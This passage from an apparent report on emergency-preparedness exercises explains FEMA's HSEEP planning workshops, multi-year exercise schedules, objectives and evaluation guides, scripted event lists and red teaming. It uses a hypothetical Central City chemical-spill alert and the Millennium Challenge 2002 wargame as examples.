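The opposite problem is holding only tabletop exercises. Tabletops are attractive because they can take as little as a morning, need no vehicles, and are easy for senior officials to attend. FEMA recommends reminding players that they are in a "no-fault environment", which encourages frank discussion and makes the exercise more comfortable than a timed test. FEMA also lists "validate plans and procedures" as a goal for participants, so an organization could easily conclude that a successful tabletop has shown that its plan works.

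A tabletop exercise can only partly validate a plan. Players may notice that two departments each expect the other to act, or that nobody has authority to approve a message. They cannot find out whether staff can send an alert within 15 minutes, because they only describe what they would do. If Central City had stopped after its tabletop exercise, it would have had a better annex but would not have known that one of its duty officers could not log in.

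An organization without a usable procedure should probably hold a workshop next and try to write one, since a drill would not provide it. If it cannot write one, more discussion may still be worthwhile, provided each exercise settles a question or produces something the next one can use. An organization that repeats the same tabletop every year and records the same weaknesses is not following a progressive approach, even if its scenarios become more elaborate.

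## Planning workshops and multi-year exercise schedules

Central City's alert exercises took two years, and a real city would have to schedule them around exercises for every other hazard it faces. Officials set the schedule at the Integrated Preparedness Planning Workshop (IPPW), where they agree on a few priorities, and publish it as an Integrated Preparedness Plan (IPP).

### What happens at the workshop

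FEMA recommends inviting senior leaders to the planning workshop, along with the managers of planning, training, exercise and grant programs, people who know the community's risks, and the agencies that would respond to an emergency. It also recommends inviting the wider community, including hospitals and advocates for people with disabilities. FEMA's *Integrated Preparedness Planning Workshop Guide* (2020) adds that participants should have authority to commit staff and resources to whatever they schedule.

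Much of the work comes before the meeting. The host asks each organization for its hazard information, corrective actions and outside requirements, then circulates the previous plan and a summary of the past year's exercise reports. At the workshop, small groups list the factors that should shape the priorities. FEMA sorts these factors into four groups:

- Threats and hazards, taken from local and national risk assessments.
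- Areas for improvement and capabilities, including corrective actions from exercises and real incidents, weaknesses that people have noticed, and newly acquired equipment.
- External sources and requirements, such as industry reports, homeland security strategies and the terms of grants.
- Accreditation standards and regulations.

FEMA's sample agenda runs from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. Participants get 90 minutes to identify the factors, an hour to set priorities, and 90 minutes after lunch to build the schedule. Most of the remaining time goes to improvement planning and ways of tracking progress. FEMA gives no formula for weighing, say, a failed exercise against a grant condition, so the group has to decide by discussion. An hour is not long for choosing several years' priorities, so people who arrive with a proposal probably have an advantage.

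To choose exercises, participants ask which plans have changed, which teams need practice, which corrective actions need checking, and what training must come first. They set approximate dates for exercises in the first year and tentative dates for later ones. The host then sends everyone the finished plan.

A state may need most of a year to complete this planning. The Washington Emergency Management Division's *2026-2028 Integrated Preparedness Plan* (2025) sets out 15 milestones. Local and tribal governments hold their workshops in January and February, the state sets its own priorities in April and May, and the state workshop follows in July or August. The division publishes the plan between September and December. Local planners forecast activities by month for the first year, by quarter for the second, and by year for the third.

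### Los Angeles, 2024 to 2026

The City of Los Angeles Emergency Management Department's *Integrated Preparedness Plan (IPP) 2024-2026* (2026) assigns one hazard and four core capabilities to each year. Operational coordination and situational assessment (working out what is happening and telling decision-makers) are assigned every year, and the table shows the other two. The table includes seminars among the exercises, as HSEEP does, although the city lists them as training, and it omits the planning workshop held each April.

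| Year | Hazard | Capabilities particular to that year | Scheduled exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Adverse weather | Mass care services; economic recovery | Three seminars, three tabletops, two functional exercises |
| 2025 | Cyber attack | Logistics and supply chain management; infrastructure systems | Three seminars, one tabletop, one functional exercise |
| 2026 | Civil unrest | Public information and warning; health and social services | None listed |

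The city ties exercises to priorities by giving each capability its own column in the calendar. In 2025, for example, infrastructure systems became a priority, with a focus on restoring electricity. The city's 2023 risk and capability assessments had found too few staff to restore services and too little advance planning with major utilities. Planners therefore scheduled a seminar on the subject for October and a tabletop exercise for December. FEMA intends planners to schedule exercises this way, in response to known weaknesses.

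The years also overlap. The functional exercise in January 2024 was part of the 2023–2024 cycle, and a tabletop the next month covered natural and cultural resources, which had been a priority in 2023. The calendar for 2026 is empty, but the city may have held exercises that year without adding them to the plan.

Smaller programs may schedule very little. A coordinator and two deputies wrote the *Integrated Preparedness Plan* for 2026 to 2028 for Waukesha County Emergency Management in Wisconsin. The plan schedules one firm exercise, a tabletop on damage assessment in 2028. For 2027, the county intends to develop a tabletop kit for its municipalities and to "explore" hosting a communications workshop. Hazardous materials are one of its four priorities, but the plan has no exercise on them. Yet respondents to the county's survey had named a lack of regular exercises as one reason for gaps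 in preparedness.

### How a hazard gets onto the schedule

The City of Los Angeles Emergency Management Department used existing risk assessments and recent events to justify choosing each of its three hazards. For adverse weather, it cited five federal disaster declarations in 2023 and 2024; for cyber attack, ransomware attacks on the city's housing authority and school district in 2022; and for civil unrest, protests in 2020, 2022 and 2023.

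Waukesha County Emergency Management started from a hazard plan written in 2021 and a survey, with 60 responses, that asked the public about their experience of disasters over the previous ten years. Respondents could also say what they felt least prepared for, but few people are likely to name a hazard that has never affected them and is not on the county's list.

These inputs let a city plan exercises for hazards other than its last disaster. Los Angeles, for example, chose a pandemic as one of its scenarios in 2019, shortly before COVID-19. A city can also schedule an exercise for a hazard before the response plan is finished. The county cybersecurity plan that Los Angeles listed for its 2025 cyber attack exercises was still in development.

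But pandemics were already a familiar item in national risk assessments. A hazard missing from those assessments needs someone to argue for including it in the exercise schedule, or a rule that requires it. FEMA's list of factors leaves some room for such an argument, because a participant could bring an industry report about AI or describe a weakness that no exercise has yet revealed. The other participants would still have to give up part of their schedule for the new hazard.

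Senior leaders can add a hazard directly. The Principals Committee of the National Security Council sets priorities for the National Exercise Program, and FEMA's *Principals' Exercise Priorities* lists six for 2023 to 2026:

- climate resilience
- coordination of complex incidents
- cybersecurity of critical infrastructure
- public health emergencies
- supply chains
- recovery

None of these priorities is about AI. State and local governments that ask for federal help with an exercise do not have to follow the priorities, but FEMA encourages them to.

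Legislators can also require exercises. The California Legislature's *AB 1200* would have required the state's emergency office, Cal OES, to hold a tabletop exercise on catastrophic disasters every two years. Cal OES estimated that this would cost about $3.57 million in the first year and $2.82 million each year after that, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1200 (Caloza)* (2025). The governor vetoed the bill.

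A large public event can shape an exercise schedule just as a rule can. Cal OES's *Integrated Preparedness Plan 2026-2029* (2026) has a separate calendar for the 2026 soccer World Cup, with five exercises on subjects such as a chemical attack and an explosion. Otherwise, Cal OES mostly helps with exercises that local governments request based on real events and past after-action reports.

None of these routes has yet put an AI exercise on the schedule in Los Angeles, Waukesha County or Indiana. The Indiana Department of Homeland Security's *Integrated Preparedness 2026-2029 Schedule* (2026) covers communications failures, utility outages, cybersecurity, damage assessment, critical infrastructure, terrorism, severe weather, radiological emergencies and "human-caused incidents". Three schedules are a very small sample, and another jurisdiction may well have planned an AI exercise. A cybersecurity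 exercise could also include an AI system in its scenario without mentioning it in the title.

APWA's *NHSC Agenda*, an account of discussions among homeland security and emergency management groups in 2026, lists AI among growing threats. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, AI developers in California must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, which also publishes the state's exercise schedule. Those reports are confidential, but they could give Cal OES a reason to propose an AI exercise before any local government asks for one.

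### Coordination, and the influence of grants

The main argument for a shared schedule is that it prevents waste. Polk County, Iowa's *Multi-Year Training & Exercise Plan* lists lower costs, less duplication and less "exercise fatigue" as its reasons for having one. The case is strongest where many organizations draw on the same people. The Oregon Department of Emergency Management's *State Integrated Preparedness Plan 2026–2029* covers about 300 exercises, which the department thinks is only a fraction of the likely total. Without a common calendar, two counties could easily ask the same hospital to take part in exercises in the same week.

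It is harder to show that the schedule improves preparedness. Oregon's previous plan had eight priorities, and emergency managers rated the state's capability in each on a scale of 1 to 5. Between 2023 and 2025, five average scores rose, two fell and one did not change, and no score moved by more than 0.2. The scores are self-assessments, and Oregon might have done worse without a plan, but they are not evidence of a large benefit.

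A state may also plan few activities for a priority it has chosen. Mass care, which includes shelter and food for survivors, has the lowest score of Oregon's current priorities but accounts for only 1% of planned training. Cybersecurity is one of Alaska's three state priorities. However, the Alaska Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Management's *State of Alaska 2025-2027 Integrated Preparedness Plan* (2023), which the division updated in April 2025, lists no cybersecurity exercise between January and October 2025. It does list exercises on earthquakes, wildfires and a volcanic eruption, mostly in a column for miscellaneous activities.

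Critics also worry that officials schedule the exercises their funders want. *From Priority to Policy Choice* (Moravec, 2025) describes how FEMA requires states and urban areas to spend a minimum share of certain grants on national priority areas. The requirement can determine which local projects go ahead. In 2025 FEMA removed domestic violent extremism and community preparedness from the list, and some people took this as a sign that it thought the threat from extremism had fallen.

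FEMA wants grants to influence the exercise schedule. Its *NIMS Alert 32-20* (2020) criticized the earlier workshop model for failing to integrate grant priorities, risk assessments and planning. The influence is visible in California, whose three preparedness priorities (planning, operational coordination and community resilience) match those of a FEMA grant.

This does not show that grants have distorted California's choices. Planning and operational coordination are so broad that almost any exercise could count toward them, and the state's own assessment had found gaps in all three areas. Alaska's calendar also suggests that local agencies keep exercising for the hazards that worry them, whatever the official priorities. The criticism is more convincing for a small program that can afford only one or two exercises, because a grant condition might take up its whole schedule.

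Funders can also prompt planners to schedule exercises on new hazards. FEMA's *Integrated Preparedness Plan (IPP) Central City and Liberty County*, a sample plan for 2021 to 2023, lists "emerging threats" among the priority areas of the grants the city receives. If FEMA named AI as a grant priority, many states would probably schedule an exercise on it within a year or two.

### How slow the cycle is

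Several parts of the process are slow. Los Angeles based its 2026 priorities on a 2023 assessment. Waukesha County based its plan through 2028 on a hazard list from 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Washington's counties complete their full assessments every three years.

A progressive series then adds further delay. Indiana's terrorism series begins with a workshop in early 2027 and reaches a functional exercise in late 2028. Its severe weather series follows the same pattern a year later. The Indiana Department of Homeland Security has not yet chosen topics for a state workshop and a seminar in 2029. If it chose AI for both and kept to the pattern, the functional exercise would take place in late 2030.

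The calendar is much more flexible. The Indiana Department of Homeland Security's *Integrated Preparedness 2026-2028 Schedule* (November 2025) listed five exercises for 2026, not counting planning workshops. By April 2026 the department had kept two and replaced or changed the other three. Oregon's new plan schedules 65% of its exercises for 2026 and only 2% for 2029, and the state's agencies can add, change or remove activities throughout the year.

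Some changes to an exercise schedule have causes outside the state's control. The Nevada Office of Emergency Management's *DHS Shutdown Effects* (2026) lists delayed grants and requirements that changed partway through. During a lapse in federal funding in 2026, FEMA suspended all activities of its National Training and Education Division that did not directly support the World Cup. A state that had scheduled a suspended course before an exercise would have had to postpone the exercise or hold it with untrained staff.

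Deciding that a hazard matters therefore takes longer than finding a date for an exercise on it. An agency that wanted to discuss an AI hazard could hold a seminar or tabletop within months, because HSEEP does not prohibit exercises outside the plan. It could also reserve one discussion-based exercise a year for a topic that leaders choose a few months ahead. This would cost little and would not depend on a three-year-old risk assessment.

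## Objectives, capability targets and evaluation guides

Once an exercise has a date, its planning team has to decide what the players should be able to do and how an evaluator would know whether they had done it. The team starts with one of the program's priorities and works down to actions that someone can watch and time. For Central City's alert system, the steps might be:

1. Priority: respond better to chemical spills.
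2. Objective: alert the public within 15 minutes of the first notification.
3. Capability: public information and warning, from the national list.
4. Capability target: reach a stated number of people within a stated time.
5. Critical tasks: take the report, draft the alert, send it, and tell the schools.

Evaluators later work back up the list. They check the critical tasks and the target, and then judge the capability as a whole.

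### Writing an objective

FEMA recommends that objectives be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound (SMART). Its Central City example names the staff, the communications annex and a 15-minute limit, so an evaluator knows whom to watch, which document to read beforehand and how much time to allow.

The example does not specify how many residents the alert must reach, so staff could meet the objective by warning a tenth of the people in danger. The clock also starts at the first notification rather than at the spill. If a tanker begins leaking at 9:40 and nobody reports it until 10:02, an alert at 10:16 is recorded as taking 14 minutes and counts as a success, although the gas has been spreading for 36 minutes. This is fair to the alert staff, who cannot act on a spill they have not heard about, but it is a poor measure of how well the city protects people.

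Requiring exercise objectives to be "achievable" can also be awkward, because capability targets are aspirations. A team that uses the same 15 minutes for both the objective and the target has to choose between a test that staff will probably pass and one that shows how far they still are from the target.

FEMA recommends a "reasonable number" of objectives for each exercise. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a review of earlier research, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) recommend choosing one primary aim early, since the exercise type, facilitation and evaluation methods depend on it. Most of the articles they reviewed described exercises with several aims. Training and testing are particularly hard to combine. If a facilitator helps the duty officer find the right message template, the officer learns something useful,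 but the exercise no longer tests whether the officer could have found it alone.

### Capability targets and critical tasks

A capability target states how much of a capability an organization wants, and how fast. FEMA's example is about hazardous releases and has blanks for the numbers. In *L0146*, FEMA fills them in:

| Part of the target | What it means | FEMA's example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical task | The action | Assess and contain the release, and begin cleaning it up |
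| Impact | How much | One release site |
| Timeframe | How fast | Within one hour of the incident |

Changing one number in a capability target can change the resources a city needs. A single hazardous materials team might manage one site in an hour, but three sites at once, perhaps after a train derailment, would require more crews or help from a neighboring city. The city is supposed to take these numbers from its risk assessment.

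FEMA uses "critical task" both for the action in a capability target and for the smaller steps that evaluators check. For a hazardous release, those steps might include sending out the team, identifying the chemical and sealing the leak. Planners can take them from the organization's operations plans, its standard operating procedures, or professional standards. HSEEP's *Developing Exercise Evaluation Guides* (2013) adds past after-action reports, which planners can check for recurring problems. According to FEMA, critical tasks reflect the activities that emergency managers "routinely plan for". This works well for chemical spills, but planners have less to draw on for an unfamiliar hazard.

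### An evaluation guide for the alert objective

Planners record all of this on a form called an Exercise Evaluation Guide (EEG), with one EEG for each objective. The planning team fills in the targets, tasks and sources before the exercise, and evaluators add their observations and ratings. FEMA wants evaluators to record how long a task took as well as whether players met the time limit. It also wants them to leave out players' names, but this gives limited protection in a city with one duty officer per shift, where readers could often work out who was involved.

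The EEG below is for the functional exercise in month 17 of Central City's series. The objective is FEMA's, and the rest is hypothetical.

- Objective: receive, develop and send a public alert about a hazardous spill within 15 minutes of the initial notification, in line with the communications annex.
- Capability: public information and warning.
- Capability target: within 15 minutes of the initial notification, warn 6,000 phone subscribers and three schools in the affected area.

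| Critical task | Source | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Take the report and call the duty officer | Dispatch procedure | The report came in at 10:02, and dispatch called the duty officer at 10:05. |
| Draft and approve the alert | Communications annex and message templates | The duty officer finished at 10:13, after spending two minutes looking for the right template. |
| Send the alert | Notification system manual | The alert went out at 10:16 in test mode, with all 6,000 numbers on the list. |
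| Give schools the same instructions as the public | Communications annex | Police phoned all three schools by 10:16. They told two to evacuate, but the alert told everyone to stay indoors. |

Target rating: performed with major challenges (M).

The rating comes from a four-level scale that FEMA sets out in *L0146*:

| Rating | Did players achieve the objective? | What else did evaluators see? |
|---|---|---|
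| Performed without challenges (P) | Yes | No harm to other activities, no added health or safety risk, and no breach of plans, rules or laws |
| Performed with some challenges (S) | Yes | The same as for P, but with room to work better or faster |
| Performed with major challenges (M) | Yes | Harm to other activities, an added health or safety risk, or a breach of plans, rules or laws |
| Unable to be performed (U) | No | Nothing further required |

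Central City is rated M (performed with major challenges) because two schools would have sent children outside during a gas leak. Its alert took only 14 minutes, so timing alone would not have revealed the problem.

The scale has some odd results if evaluators take it literally. The top three ratings all require players to achieve the objective, so an alert after 16 minutes gets a U, the same as no alert at all. Most evaluators would probably be more lenient, but then they would be using their own definitions. A duty officer who warns people sooner by ignoring a bad rule in the annex could also get an M for departing from the plan.

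Evaluators rate each target, then use those ratings to decide on one rating for the whole capability. FEMA's *L0146* gives no formula for combining them. Secure Community Network's *Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2024) has a space for an average of points but assigns no point values to the four ratings. An average could also hide a serious failure. For example, a city might draft its alerts perfectly but be unable to send them, leaving its residents without a warning.

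Other organizations have kept the four labels but changed the targets or definitions that go with them. The Transportation Research Board's *Exercise Evaluation Guide Template* (2026) uses "exercise goals" in place of FEMA's capability targets. Secure Community Network's definitions leave out health and safety risks. An M may therefore not mean quite the same thing on different organizations' forms.

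FEMA lists EEGs among the documents for discussion-based exercises and counts what players say in those exercises as an action. A P rating from a tabletop exercise may therefore mean only that somebody described the right steps.

In *Improving the HSEEP Templates*, Riecker objects to the form's space for observation notes, though he finds the first part useful, with its objective, capability, target, tasks and sources. He would have evaluators write a statement, an analysis and a recommendation for each observation, so that the report's author could use their work directly. This seems sensible, although an evaluator trying to follow three conversations may have time only for notes and would have to write the analysis afterward.

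### From observation to root cause

After the exercise, evaluators compare what happened with the plans, consider what effect any difference had, and look for its cause.

In Central City, the evaluators would first combine their notes with phone logs and the notification system's records into a single timeline of who did what, when, where and how. FEMA calls this event reconstruction. They would examine the reasons later. The timeline shows that police told two schools to evacuate, although the annex requires schools to get the same instructions as the public. In a real spill, children would probably breathe the gas as a result.

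The next step is root cause analysis, in which each answer leads to another question:

- Why did police tell the schools to evacuate? They had not seen the alert.
- Why had they not seen it? The duty officer sends it only to residents' phones.
- Why does nobody else pass it on? The annex requires matching instructions but gives no one the job of sharing the wording.

An evaluator who stopped at the first answer might recommend more training for the police. The police would then know the rule but still not have the text. The third answer leads to the shared script that the city adopts. Evaluators could also ask why the annex's writers overlooked the problem, but they have to judge for themselves when another "why" would no longer help.

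FEMA's activities guide, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) Course* (2022), gives students sample findings that include their causes. A hazardous materials team takes 20 minutes to reach a spill because new dispatchers have not learned the procedure. It then takes 60 minutes to identify the chemical because its detection equipment cannot recognize enough materials. If the second period began when the first ended, the team was still assessing the release after 80 minutes and would have missed the one-hour target in FEMA's other example. The first delay calls for training and the second for equipment, a difference that a "U" rating alone would not show.

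Another of the sample causes is less convincing. Only 45% of the residents who should have sheltered in place did so properly, and the explanation given is that nobody had taught the procedure to people in a new apartment complex. Unless most of the area's residents lived in that complex, there must have been another cause. Real evaluators can easily make the same mistake, because the first plausible cause they find often explains only part of the problem.

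All of this depends on a prior standard, which the Central City EEG lists in its "source" column. Without the annex, evaluators could still notice that the schools had received contradictory advice, which is bad under any plan, but they could not say whether the duty officer should have waited for the fire department to identify the chemical. Root cause analysis has the same limit because it starts from an action that somebody expected. Setting targets where no plan exists is a separate and harder problem.

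A plan may set the wrong standard. FEMA tells evaluators to ask whether the plans support the tasks, and whether players' actions had positive, negative or neutral consequences. An evaluator who answers these questions carefully can report that the duty officer was right and the annex was wrong, even if a reader would infer the opposite from the rating.

### Would another evaluator agree?

Two people watching Central City's exercise might well rate it differently. One could give an M because of the schools, while the other could treat the police's phone calls as a separate activity and give the alert an S. There is little research on whether evaluators agree with each other (reliability) or whether a good rating means that a community would do well in a real emergency (validity), and apparently none that settles either question for FEMA's EEG.

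Beerens and Tehler (2016) surveyed the literature in *Scoping the field of disaster exercise evaluation* and found that researchers often use exercises in their work but seldom study the evaluations. Beerens and Tehler said authors urgently need to present the evidence behind any claim that an evaluation method is useful.

Chambers and colleagues found a similar weakness nine years later. They screened 353 search results and 86 studies from an earlier review, and included 15 studies relevant to improving public health exercises. Ten of these each described a single exercise. Only six of the 15 gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria, and only two gave enough to meet all of them. Many of the lessons were reflections by people who had designed the exercise. The evaluations may be correct, but readers often have no way to check them.

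A search for tested tools also found few. *Tools for Assessment of Country Preparedness for Public Health Emergencies* describes a screening of 1,459 journal articles that yielded only two tools of sufficient quality, one of them an exercise evaluation tool from the Harvard School of Public Health. The search was for ways to assess whole countries, so it may have missed tools for a city or a hospital.

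Validity is especially hard to study because it is difficult to compare exercise ratings with later performance. In *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014) point out that agencies use exercises as a substitute for large public health emergencies because such emergencies are rare. According to Chambers and colleagues, the framework is based on documents from more than 70 exercises and consultations with 61 experts. This evidence is a good basis for deciding what to measure, but it does not show that two evaluators would give the same score.

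*The Incident Management Measurement Tool (IMMT)* (Parks, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed recent test, but of a different instrument, which researchers at RAND and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed for health departments. The researchers started with 135 possible questions, cut them to 58 with the help of about 50 experts, and finished with 45 after trials in 23 incidents, a handful of which were full-scale exercises. The tool consists of a survey of the people managing the incident and a form for an outside "peer assessor".

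The researchers tested the survey with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to related questions move together. The usual minimum is 0.70. Four of the survey's five subject areas met that minimum in both of the later rounds of testing. The fifth, which had only three questions, did not. People took about 14 minutes to complete the survey.

These results provide little evidence about EEG ratings, however. Cronbach's alpha measures agreement between questions, not between evaluators. The peer assessor's role is closer to an exercise evaluator's, but the researchers left the peer assessors' scores out of the statistical analysis because each assessment produced only one. Most sites used only the survey. To check validity, the researchers compared the survey scores with the respondents' own opinions of how well the incident had gone, but a team that misjudged its performance could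 have made the same mistake in both.

FEMA could easily test the exercise evaluation guide (EEG) directly by filming one functional exercise, giving the recording and the same blank EEG to 20 trained evaluators, and comparing their ratings. This would test only reliability, but it would show whether evaluators consistently distinguish "performed with some challenges" (S) from "performed with major challenges" (M).

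A low rating can also reflect a badly designed exercise. If a simulator gave Central City's duty officer the wrong street name, the alert would be late through no fault of the city. Chambers and colleagues report advice to evaluate the exercise's design as well as the agency's response. Sheikhbardsiri, Nekoei-Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises*, built a tool for evaluating exercise design, starting by interviewing 25 health professionals who work on disasters.

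### Evaluators and targets from the same organization

In *L0146*, FEMA allows evaluators to rate their own agencies but warns that they "may have pressures to favor outcomes for their agency". It considers nonparticipating local agencies the best source of evaluators. The evaluation chapter of the HSEEP doctrine has no such warning. It asks for evaluators with experience and subject expertise, who are easiest to find inside the agency.

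An outside evaluator may not know that Central City's dispatchers and duty officers use different radio channels, or why. Parks and colleagues advise choosing peer assessors who are distant enough to be objective and expert enough to be credible. A duty officer from the next county would fit that description, although two counties that evaluate each other every year may both become lenient. None of these sources measures how much evaluators favor their own agencies. For a small city, pairing one outsider with a local evaluator is probably a reasonable compromise, especially if they rate the exercise separately before comparing notes.

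Organizations also set their own targets, so a city that wants good ratings can choose easy ones. FEMA favors local targets because plans and procedures differ between organizations, and evaluators need exercise evaluation guides that match them. A town with 900 residents and one part-time emergency manager would learn little from failing a target written for Los Angeles.

The research gives this argument some support. Chambers and colleagues say that exercises for comparing agencies need standard methods and measures, while exercises for finding faults in an agency's plans need more detailed information suited to the place. The EEG is better for finding faults, because ratings against different local targets cannot be combined into a statewide figure.

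A target that fits the local plan may still not fit the hazard. Suppose gas from Central City's chemical plant could reach the nearest homes in ten minutes. A 15-minute target would be too slow even if it matched the annex, and staff could earn a P for a warning that came too late. Planners can catch this mismatch by taking the timeframe from the risk assessment, as FEMA intends, and changing the annex to match. If they copy the 15 minutes from the annex, the exercise can show only that staff follow the plan.

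## Scripted events and opponents who adapt

Central City's evaluators knew before the functional exercise that dispatch would get a call about a leaking tanker at 10:02, so they were ready to time the response. The planners had put the call in the Master Scenario Events List (MSEL), the schedule of scripted events and expected player actions that staff follow in an operations-based exercise. FEMA wants the list to ensure that the events that give players a chance to meet every objective happen.

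### What goes into the list

Each entry has ten fields: event number, scenario time, event type, means of delivery, sender, recipient, message, expected response, exercise objective, and notes. Controllers and evaluators use the notes to record what actually happened. FEMA has three types of event:

- An inject is a scripted message or event that exercise staff deliver to a player.
- An expected action is something that planners think a player will do.
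- A contingency inject is a message that staff hold in reserve and deliver if a player does not take an important expected action.

Here is part of a hypothetical list for Central City's functional exercise, with some of the fields combined. All five entries belong to the alert objective.

| Number and time | Type | Who and how | Message or action | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10:02 | Inject | Truck driver (simulated) phones dispatch | "My tanker is leaking and people are coughing." Dispatch should call the duty officer. | Dispatch called at 10:05. |
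| 2, 10:17 | Expected action | Duty officer | Send the public alert. | The alert went out at 10:16. |
| 3, 10:20 | Expected action | Operations center | Check that all three schools have the same instructions as the public. | Nobody checked. Police had told two schools to evacuate. |
| 4, 10:25 | Contingency inject | School principal (simulated) phones the operations center | "Do I evacuate the children or keep them inside?" Staff should give every school the advice in the alert. | Staff corrected the advice by 10:31. |
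| 5, 10:40 | Inject | Reporter (simulated) e-mails the press officer | "Are the schools safe?" The reply should match the alert. | The press officer sent a correct reply at 10:52. |

The evaluator should still record the third entry as a failure. If the after-action report mentioned only that the schools had the right advice by 10:31, readers would think the city had noticed its own mistake.

### The people who run it

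The MSEL manager makes sure injects arrive on time and decides whether to release the contingency injects. Most messages come from the simulation cell, a room where controllers play the people and organizations not taking part in the exercise. One person with a phone and an e-mail account could play the driver, the principal and the reporter.

Other controllers work at the exercise sites, where they can prompt players to keep events moving. FEMA tells the staff to note the time and let play continue if players act sooner than planned.

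Players also ask unscripted questions. If the fire department asks the driver what the tanker is carrying, and a hospital asks the chemical plant, the simulators playing the driver and the plant have to give the same answer. The ground truth advisor keeps these details consistent, using a document that sets out the fixed facts of the scenario. FEMA lists the document's audience as "all participants", which by its glossary's definition includes players. This is probably a mistake, since players who had read the document would know much of what was coming.

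### Why planners use a script, and what it costs

If nobody reports a spill during the exercise, the city learns nothing about its alerts, and 30 managers have wasted a morning. With a script, planners can check in advance that each objective has an event to test it, and place an evaluator where that event will happen.

A script also helps keep people safe in a full-scale exercise, because controllers need to know when fire engines will arrive at a site full of volunteers pretending to be injured. It keeps separate sites on the same schedule too, so that a hospital does not receive mock patients before the simulated accident has happened.

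The main drawback of contingency injects is that they steer players back to the planned path. In a real spill, the principal might not have phoned, and the children would have gone outside into the gas. Everything after 10:25 shows how Central City would perform if someone had pointed out its mistake in time. FEMA says that controllers in a functional exercise typically use the MSEL to keep players' activity "within predefined boundaries".

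Planners can reduce this problem by letting a mistake have consequences before they correct it. For example, a simulator could report 20 coughing children at 10:25, and the principal would phone only if the operations center still did nothing. This would take longer and delay later events.

Planners also have to write the expected response beforehand. For a hazard without an established response, they would have to guess, and a controller might then steer players away from a better idea. It would be more honest to leave the expected response blank, record what players chose, and ask specialists afterward what would probably have followed.

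### Free play, red teams and umpires

In free play, participants choose their own actions within agreed rules, and later events depend on those choices. Slate distinguishes it from scripted war games, which are more common and require both sides to make certain attacks and responses.

A red team plays the opponent, and the defenders are the blue team. The red team can change its plan when the blue team does something unexpected, but a list of injects includes only the changes planners foresaw. With umpired outcomes, a person or panel decides what happens when the two sides meet, often with the help of rules or a computer model. The US military calls this adjudication.

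HSEEP counts games as exercises, but elsewhere people usually distinguish an exercise from a wargame. In this narrower sense of "exercise", evaluators compare people's actions with a standard. In a wargame, players make decisions against an opponent, usually without moving real forces, and nobody knows the result beforehand. Missing the 15-minute limit is a bad result for an alert exercise, but losing a wargame may be very useful to a blue team because it can reveal a weakness before a real opponent finds it.

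### Red teams in HSEEP, 2005 and 2020

HSEEP once had detailed guidance on opponents who adapt, in the U.S. Department of Homeland Security's draft *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Volume V* (2005), which covered preventing terrorist attacks. The department defined a red team as a group of subject-matter experts that reviews plans independently, acts as a devil's advocate, and plays the adversary in a controlled, realistic way.

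There were two kinds of red teaming. In analytical red teaming, participants in a workshop or tabletop exercise learned to think like a particular adversary and then planned an attack on their own procedures. This was cheaper and quicker, and suited organizations with any level of capability. Physical red teams moved people and equipment in operations-based exercises and adapted to what the players did. The draft included the functional exercise with red team as a separate exercise type.

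The department's planners still wrote an MSEL, but filled it with contingent events to cover the different courses the adversary might take. The ground truth advisor followed both teams' moves and checked every unscripted inject against the facts established so far. For fairness, the red team could use only public information to plan its attack, and one official acted as a firewall between it and the other planners.

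Evaluation was harder, since nobody knew exactly what either side would do. To deal with this, the department used an "attack tree", a diagram of every step and choice open to the attackers, from first intention to, say, a successful explosion. Before the exercise, planners marked the path they expected. Afterward, evaluators marked the path the teams had taken and compared the two. If blue had forced red off the planned path, what blue did might be worth copying. If red had passed a point where blue could have stopped it, evaluators looked for the reason blue hadn't.

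This method lets evaluators assess a response without scripting it, but planners must know what the opponent could do. The department based its fictional adversaries on the known tactics of real groups, such as violent jihadists and animal rights extremists. Planners facing a new kind of opponent could include only some of its possible actions in the tree, and evaluators would have no benchmark for an attack that was left out.

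The 2020 edition keeps little of this. FEMA retained the ground truth document, its advisor, and much of the 2005 definition, but dropped the phrase about an "unscripted move-countermove" environment, which gave the reason for the advisor's job. The glossary has no entry for "red team" or "free play". Contingency injects are now for a player who fails to act, rather than for an adversary with several options, as contingent events were in 2005.

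A game is the best remaining place for an adaptive opponent, because FEMA lets staff decide the consequences of players' moves "dynamically". But a game cannot test whether crews could carry out the players' decisions. A planner could still add a red team to a functional exercise, but would have to find the method in a 21-year-old draft or elsewhere.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The US military tried to combine free play with a large, tightly scheduled live event in Millennium Challenge 2002. The exercise ran from July 24 to August 15 and cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research group that collects declassified documents. More than 13,500 people took part across the United States. The U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the exercise's purpose as assessing "rapid decisive operations", a concept for fighting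 wars in that decade. The scenario was a conflict in the Persian Gulf in 2007.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded the red force. He described the exercise in a report dated August 12, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the department partly declassified in 2024. He expected blue to intercept his communications, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier, and his airfields signaled to aircraft with lights.

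After blue issued an ultimatum and rejected his offers to talk, Van Riper decided to strike first. According to OODA Loop, he targeted a fleet of 16 warships and amphibious vessels. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, later confirmed that red had sunk the fleet.

The control staff ruled that red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience judged from the simulation results that the losses were much heavier. When he learned that a flaw in the simulation had stopped blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, he removed every hit by those missiles, but this lowered his count of lost ships by only one. Van Riper wrote that the staff had set the losses at a level that let blue continue.

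Putting the fleet back into play was reasonable, because thousands of troops were waiting and analysts could still study blue's defeat. The later constraints on red are harder to defend. The table lists some of them, with the reasons and ratings from Van Riper's report.

| Constraint | Organizers' reason | Van Riper's rating of the effect on the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Red could not start major attacks at night | Too few staff to run the simulation around the clock | Significant |
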